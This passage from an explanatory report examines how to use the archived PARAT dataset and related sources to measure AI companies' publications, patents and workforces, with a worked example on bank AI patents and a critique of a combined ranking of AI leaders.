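The papers that companies do publish have become more open. Coakley and colleagues checked whether papers shared their code and data and described their experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them. From 2018 onwards, papers with company authors did better than purely academic ones on most comparisons. They suggest this may be because companies now mostly publish research that resembles academic work and no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, outsiders can infer little from the openness of the published papers about the research that companies keep private.

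Some AI companies have published hardly any research. In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues studied 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. They counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, which usually indicates a leading role. Over half of the companies had no such papers, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026). Together, the companies produced only about 0.1 percent of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI had nearly 40 percent of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

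The one-in-a-thousand figure covers only unicorns, which excludes public companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, so it does not measure industry's share of AI research. The study also left out blog posts and technical reports, which many startups prefer because peer review can take months or years. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its work.

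Nur Ahmed, now at the University of Arkansas, offered a commercial explanation. Drug companies can protect published discoveries with patents, but AI companies often gain little by disclosing theirs. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's large language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays it for them.

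A company's count can also be low because the database misses its work. PARAT's total for Anthropic, for example, was only nine AI articles. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 62 generative AI papers from Anthropic between 2020 and March 2025, even after adjusting for authorship. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found 86 research posts on Anthropic's website from 2021 to 2025. The periods and definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap. PARAT would have missed any research that Anthropic published only on its website.

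### AI safety papers

Companies are among the leading producers of AI safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, published in April 2025, estimated that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, only about 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number more than quadrupled in that time. Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford published the most articles, and Carnegie Mellon had the largest number of highly cited articles.

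If the error rates from ETO's tests of its classifier held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 41,000. ETO's broad definition of AI safety probably affects the total more than these errors do.

ETO's article doesn't give the number of safety papers that Google or any other company published. The Indicators include a count for each company, and ETO's *Research Almanac*, a website it was still updating in August 2026, lists the ten companies most active in the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that corporate labs had an even greater lead in citations for work on safety and reliability than for generative AI as a whole.

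A company that keeps its non-safety research secret can look more focused on safety than it is. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them on safety. If it keeps publishing those 20 but cuts its other papers from 80 to 20 to protect trade secrets, safety's share of its publications rises from 20 to 50 percent without any increase in its safety research.

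## How to use the archived data, and which conclusions to avoid

The archived Indicators work best for narrow questions about what particular companies published or patented before about 2023. An analyst can follow these steps:

1. State the question, including the kind of activity, the companies and the period.
2. Choose the indicator that fits the activity.
3. Choose a company group, or name the companies.
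4. Drop the years that ETO marked as incomplete.
5. Check which subsidiaries count toward each company.
6. Record the version of the data.
7. Compare the result with a source from outside the dataset.

### A worked example: AI patents at American banks

When the Emerging Technology Observatory launched PARAT, it suggested using it to find which S&P 500 companies filed the most AI patents in a sector such as finance. The example here is banks.

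The data can show which S&P 500 banks filed the most AI patents over the past decade. Asking which banks "lead in AI" is too vague, because a bank can lead in inventions, in staff or in how much it uses AI. Patent counts measure invention, and a bank that buys all its AI from suppliers may use a lot of it without filing any patents.

Other questions need different indicators, some of which are not in the dataset. *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) compares several indicators. AI trademarks show new products and cover firms of every size and sector, while AI patents show technical inventions and work best in sectors that patent heavily. Surveys can cover both products and inventions, but they take longer and are harder to compare between countries.

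For the bank question, the correct column in the core table is "AI patents", which counts filings. "Granted AI patents" would leave out pending applications, of which banks can have many. Bank of America (2024) reported nearly 1,100 AI and machine-learning patents and pending applications, of which patent offices had granted "more than half". A third column, "AI use cases: Banking and finance", would leave out a bank's AI patents for other purposes, such as security.

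Next, the analyst filters the table to the S&P 500 group and then by sector. The sector labels come from a Thomson Reuters classification that puts banks in the same category as fund managers and stock exchanges, so the analyst has to pick out the banks by hand and decide whether Capital One, best known for credit cards, is one. Leaving it out would change the answer because it is one of the largest filers.

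To exclude incomplete years, the analyst should add up each bank's AI patents in the yearly table only for years where the "Complete" column is true. This matters most for a bank that started patenting recently.

The "Aggregated subsidiaries" column shows which subsidiaries ETO added to each parent company, though the list is incomplete. Analysts should check separately for takeovers. For example, Capital One bought Discover, another card company, in May 2025, a year after ETO fixed the list of companies in its S&P 500 group. If Discover has its own row, analysts should add its patents to Capital One's when asking who owns the inventions now, but not when asking who made them.

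Users can identify their version of the data by the checksum on Melot and colleagues' Zenodo page, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Two files with the same checksum almost certainly contain the same data. The file name isn't enough, because one copy on Zenodo is just called parat_data.zip. The Emerging Technology Observatory asks users to cite the dataset by name with a link, and warns that extra terms may apply to the descriptive details from Crunchbase and PermID.

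For the outside check, Evident, a research company that tracks AI in finance, has a database of more than 1,500 AI patents filed by 50 major banks. Capital One, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase filed 75 percent of them. According to Banking Exchange's *Three US Banks Account for 75% of Global Banking AI Patents*, the ten largest filers are all North American and include Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Canada's TD Bank. TD would not appear in the analyst's results because it isn't in the S&P 500.

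The sources are more reliable on which banks lead in AI patents than on how many patents each has. The top three banks together would have 1,125 patents, three quarters of 1,500, but Bank of America alone reported nearly that many. *Inside Capital One Auto's innovation, patent strategy* (McDonald, 2025) put Capital One's AI patent grants at 472 in a single year. These sources probably define AI patents differently, and some may count patent documents while others count inventions. If Capital One, Bank of America or JPMorgan Chase ranked near the bottom in the Indicators, the analyst should check for a missing subsidiary or a mistake in the filters before accepting the result.

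An analyst studying companies' use of AI could try *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which scores companies for each year from 2016 to 2025. Its year-to-year changes also need caution. Truist, an American bank, scored 3 in 2019, 1 in 2020, 3 in 2021 and 1 in 2022. A bank is unlikely to adopt and abandon AI that quickly, so some of the change is probably noise.

### Uses that ETO warned against

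In its user guide, the Emerging Technology Observatory warned against using PARAT to rank companies in AI overall, calculate statistics for all the companies together, sort firms into "AI companies" and others, or draw precise conclusions about AI workers outside the United States.

Statistics for the whole dataset mislead because the companies aren't a representative sample. ETO told users to avoid statements such as "Very few PARAT companies are based in South America", which may reflect only ETO's choice of companies. It also advised against saying that a company had more AI publications than a given percentage of PARAT companies. Yet PARAT displayed each company's rank among all 691, which is nearly the same claim. ETO recommended using its company groups instead of the whole dataset. The S&P 500 is the most clearly defined of these groups.

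PARAT's data can't separate AI companies from other firms, because firms can be active in AI in ways that PARAT didn't measure. Commercial databases have a similar problem. In *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021) used language models to search 235,000 Chinese-language documents for companies involved in AI, then looked up 888 of the companies in two business databases, Crunchbase and PEData. They found 97 percent of the companies in at least one database, but only 21 percent had an AI label or description in either.

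The models misclassified some of the other 704 companies. The team checked a random 40 and found that 28 were Chinese companies with meaningful AI activity. At that rate, roughly 490 of the 704 were genuine cases without an AI label in the databases. The unlabeled companies included an electric car maker and the search company Sogou, which had helped create an AI news presenter.

PARAT's workforce data doesn't support precise claims about foreign companies because LinkedIn covers their staff poorly. The Emerging Technology Observatory therefore left workforce data out when it compared S&P 500 companies with foreign rivals.

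ETO objected to overall rankings because PARAT covered too few companies and too few kinds of activity to show who was ahead in AI. PARAT also came with no guidance on how much each measure should count. The dataset lacks other relevant measures, such as revenue from AI products and the use of computing power.

### Semafor's ranking of AI leaders

In October 2024 Semafor reported a Georgetown analysis that combined patents, research and workforce into a ranking of the top 30 AI leaders in the S&P 500, with IBM first, Amazon second and Alphabet third. CSET's *America's emerging AI leaders* (2024) credits the analysis to ETO. ETO's user guide, however, advised against using PARAT alone for overall rankings, and ETO kept the measures separate in its own article on the S&P 500.

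Semafor didn't explain how the analysis combined the three measures, and the choice of method can change the order. A simple method is to add up each company's ranks, with a lower sum being better. The table shows these sums for the ten companies with the most AI publications, using the ranks in CSET's December 2024 version of PARAT. The sums are our own calculation, not Semafor's.

| Company | Publications rank | Patents rank | AI workers rank | Sum of all three | Sum without workers |
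|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Alphabet | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Amazon | 7 | 17 | 1 | 25 | 24 |
| Tencent | 4 | 2 | 38 | 44 | 6 |
| Huawei | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Intel | 9 | 14 | 29 | 52 | 23 |
| Meta | 10 | 27 | 18 | 55 | 37 |
| Samsung | 8 | 4 | 75 | 87 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 15 | 118 | 139 | 21 |

With all three measures, Amazon ranks fourth of the ten companies. Without the workforce measure, it falls to ninth, and Tencent rises from fifth to tie with IBM for first.

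Most of Amazon's fall comes from the four Asian companies, whose worker ranks are probably far too low. Among the six American companies, Amazon drops only from fourth to fifth. Semafor's list covered only the S&P 500, so leaving out workers might have changed it less than the table suggests.

Adding the counts instead of the ranks also changes the order. IBM then totals 23,649, Alphabet 21,524, Amazon 21,023 and Microsoft 20,450, which moves Amazon up to third. Neither method has a good justification. Adding counts treats a paper, a patent and an employee as equal, and adding ranks gives Amazon the same credit for having the most AI workers whether it leads by one person or by thousands.

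Still, the combined list drew attention to companies that few people think of as active in AI. Capital One, Wells Fargo and Bank of America came soon after the top ten, Ford was 18th and Walmart was 23rd. A company that is fairly active on all three measures is easy to miss in three separate lists. A policymaker deciding which companies to consult about AI could reasonably start with a combined list, but it is poor evidence that Ford is ahead of Walmart.

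Collecting more data doesn't settle how much weight to give each measure. Fortune (2024) described an Evident index that ranks 50 large banks on 90 data points, including patents, job postings and executives' public statements. JPMorgan Chase came first, followed by Capital One, Royal Bank of Canada and Wells Fargo. Bank of America, one of the three banks with the most AI patents, was not in the top four.

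### What other users took from PARAT

Journalists mostly used PARAT to compare American and Chinese companies. According to CSET, an article in *Nature* used it to report that Alphabet and Microsoft led in highly cited AI research, while Baidu and Tencent excelled in patent filings. The data can support claims like these, about a single measure, for the companies it covers.

Semafor also reported that two less famous Chinese companies, the video app Kuaishou and the financial group Ping An, ranked fifth and sixth for recent growth in AI research. ETO's Zachary Arnold argued that observers should follow companies like these as well as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Their growth ranks are a good reason to examine the two companies more closely, though small totals can inflate growth rates.

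Digital Watch's *Alphabet behind the wheel* called Samsung the only Korean company in the top 100. ETO's data couldn't support that claim, because ETO didn't cover every Korean company and others might have made the list. The article also reported 98.2 percent annual growth in Huawei's papers at major conferences without giving the number of papers.

The workforce figure is a single count of each company's AI workers from the latest update. It is easy to misread as a ten-year total, because the publication and patent totals in the same table cover ten years. Makaryan made this mistake in a notice about the dataset.

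The dataset is also available to academic researchers through Princeton University's data catalogue.

### Where to find newer data

Epoch AI has a free database of the leading AI developers' revenue, funding, staff, computing spending and user numbers. The figures come from company statements and news reports, and Epoch AI rates its confidence in each. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that it was still updating the database in late November 2026. It also reports growth that PARAT did not measure, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

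Epoch AI's database covers far fewer companies than PARAT did. According to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the September 2025 version covered seven companies and had no data on papers or patents. Its staff counts are not directly comparable across companies, because the main chart includes only the AI division for a company like Google but the whole company, including support staff, for OpenAI.

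Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can show where the companies plan to expand. In one analysis, it found 21 open roles at OpenAI related to designing its own chips and none at Anthropic. Postings can't replace PARAT's workforce counts, since one posting may lead to several hires or none.

Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index covers publications, patents, talent and notable models across the whole field. It is more useful than PARAT for comparing companies with universities, or one country with another.

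ETO's PATHWISE maps US AI and cybersecurity workers and job postings by state and metropolitan area. According to ETO, its workforce data run from January 2025 to April 2026, so they are newer than PARAT's. PATHWISE can help show where AI workers are, but not which companies employ them. Licensing restrictions prevent ETO from offering the dataset for download. For patents, the *ETO Blog* shows how to use another ETO tool, the Map of Patents, to survey inventions in a field such as robotics.

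None of these sources gives papers, patents and staff for hundreds of companies under one set of rules. An analyst who needs newer publication counts can rebuild part of the series by searching OpenAlex, one of the open databases behind the MAC, for the companies' Research Organization Registry codes, which are in the id table. The results won't match ETO's exactly, because ETO combined several databases and used its own classifier to find AI papers. The analyst should recount the earlier years in the same way rather than add new figures to ETO's series.
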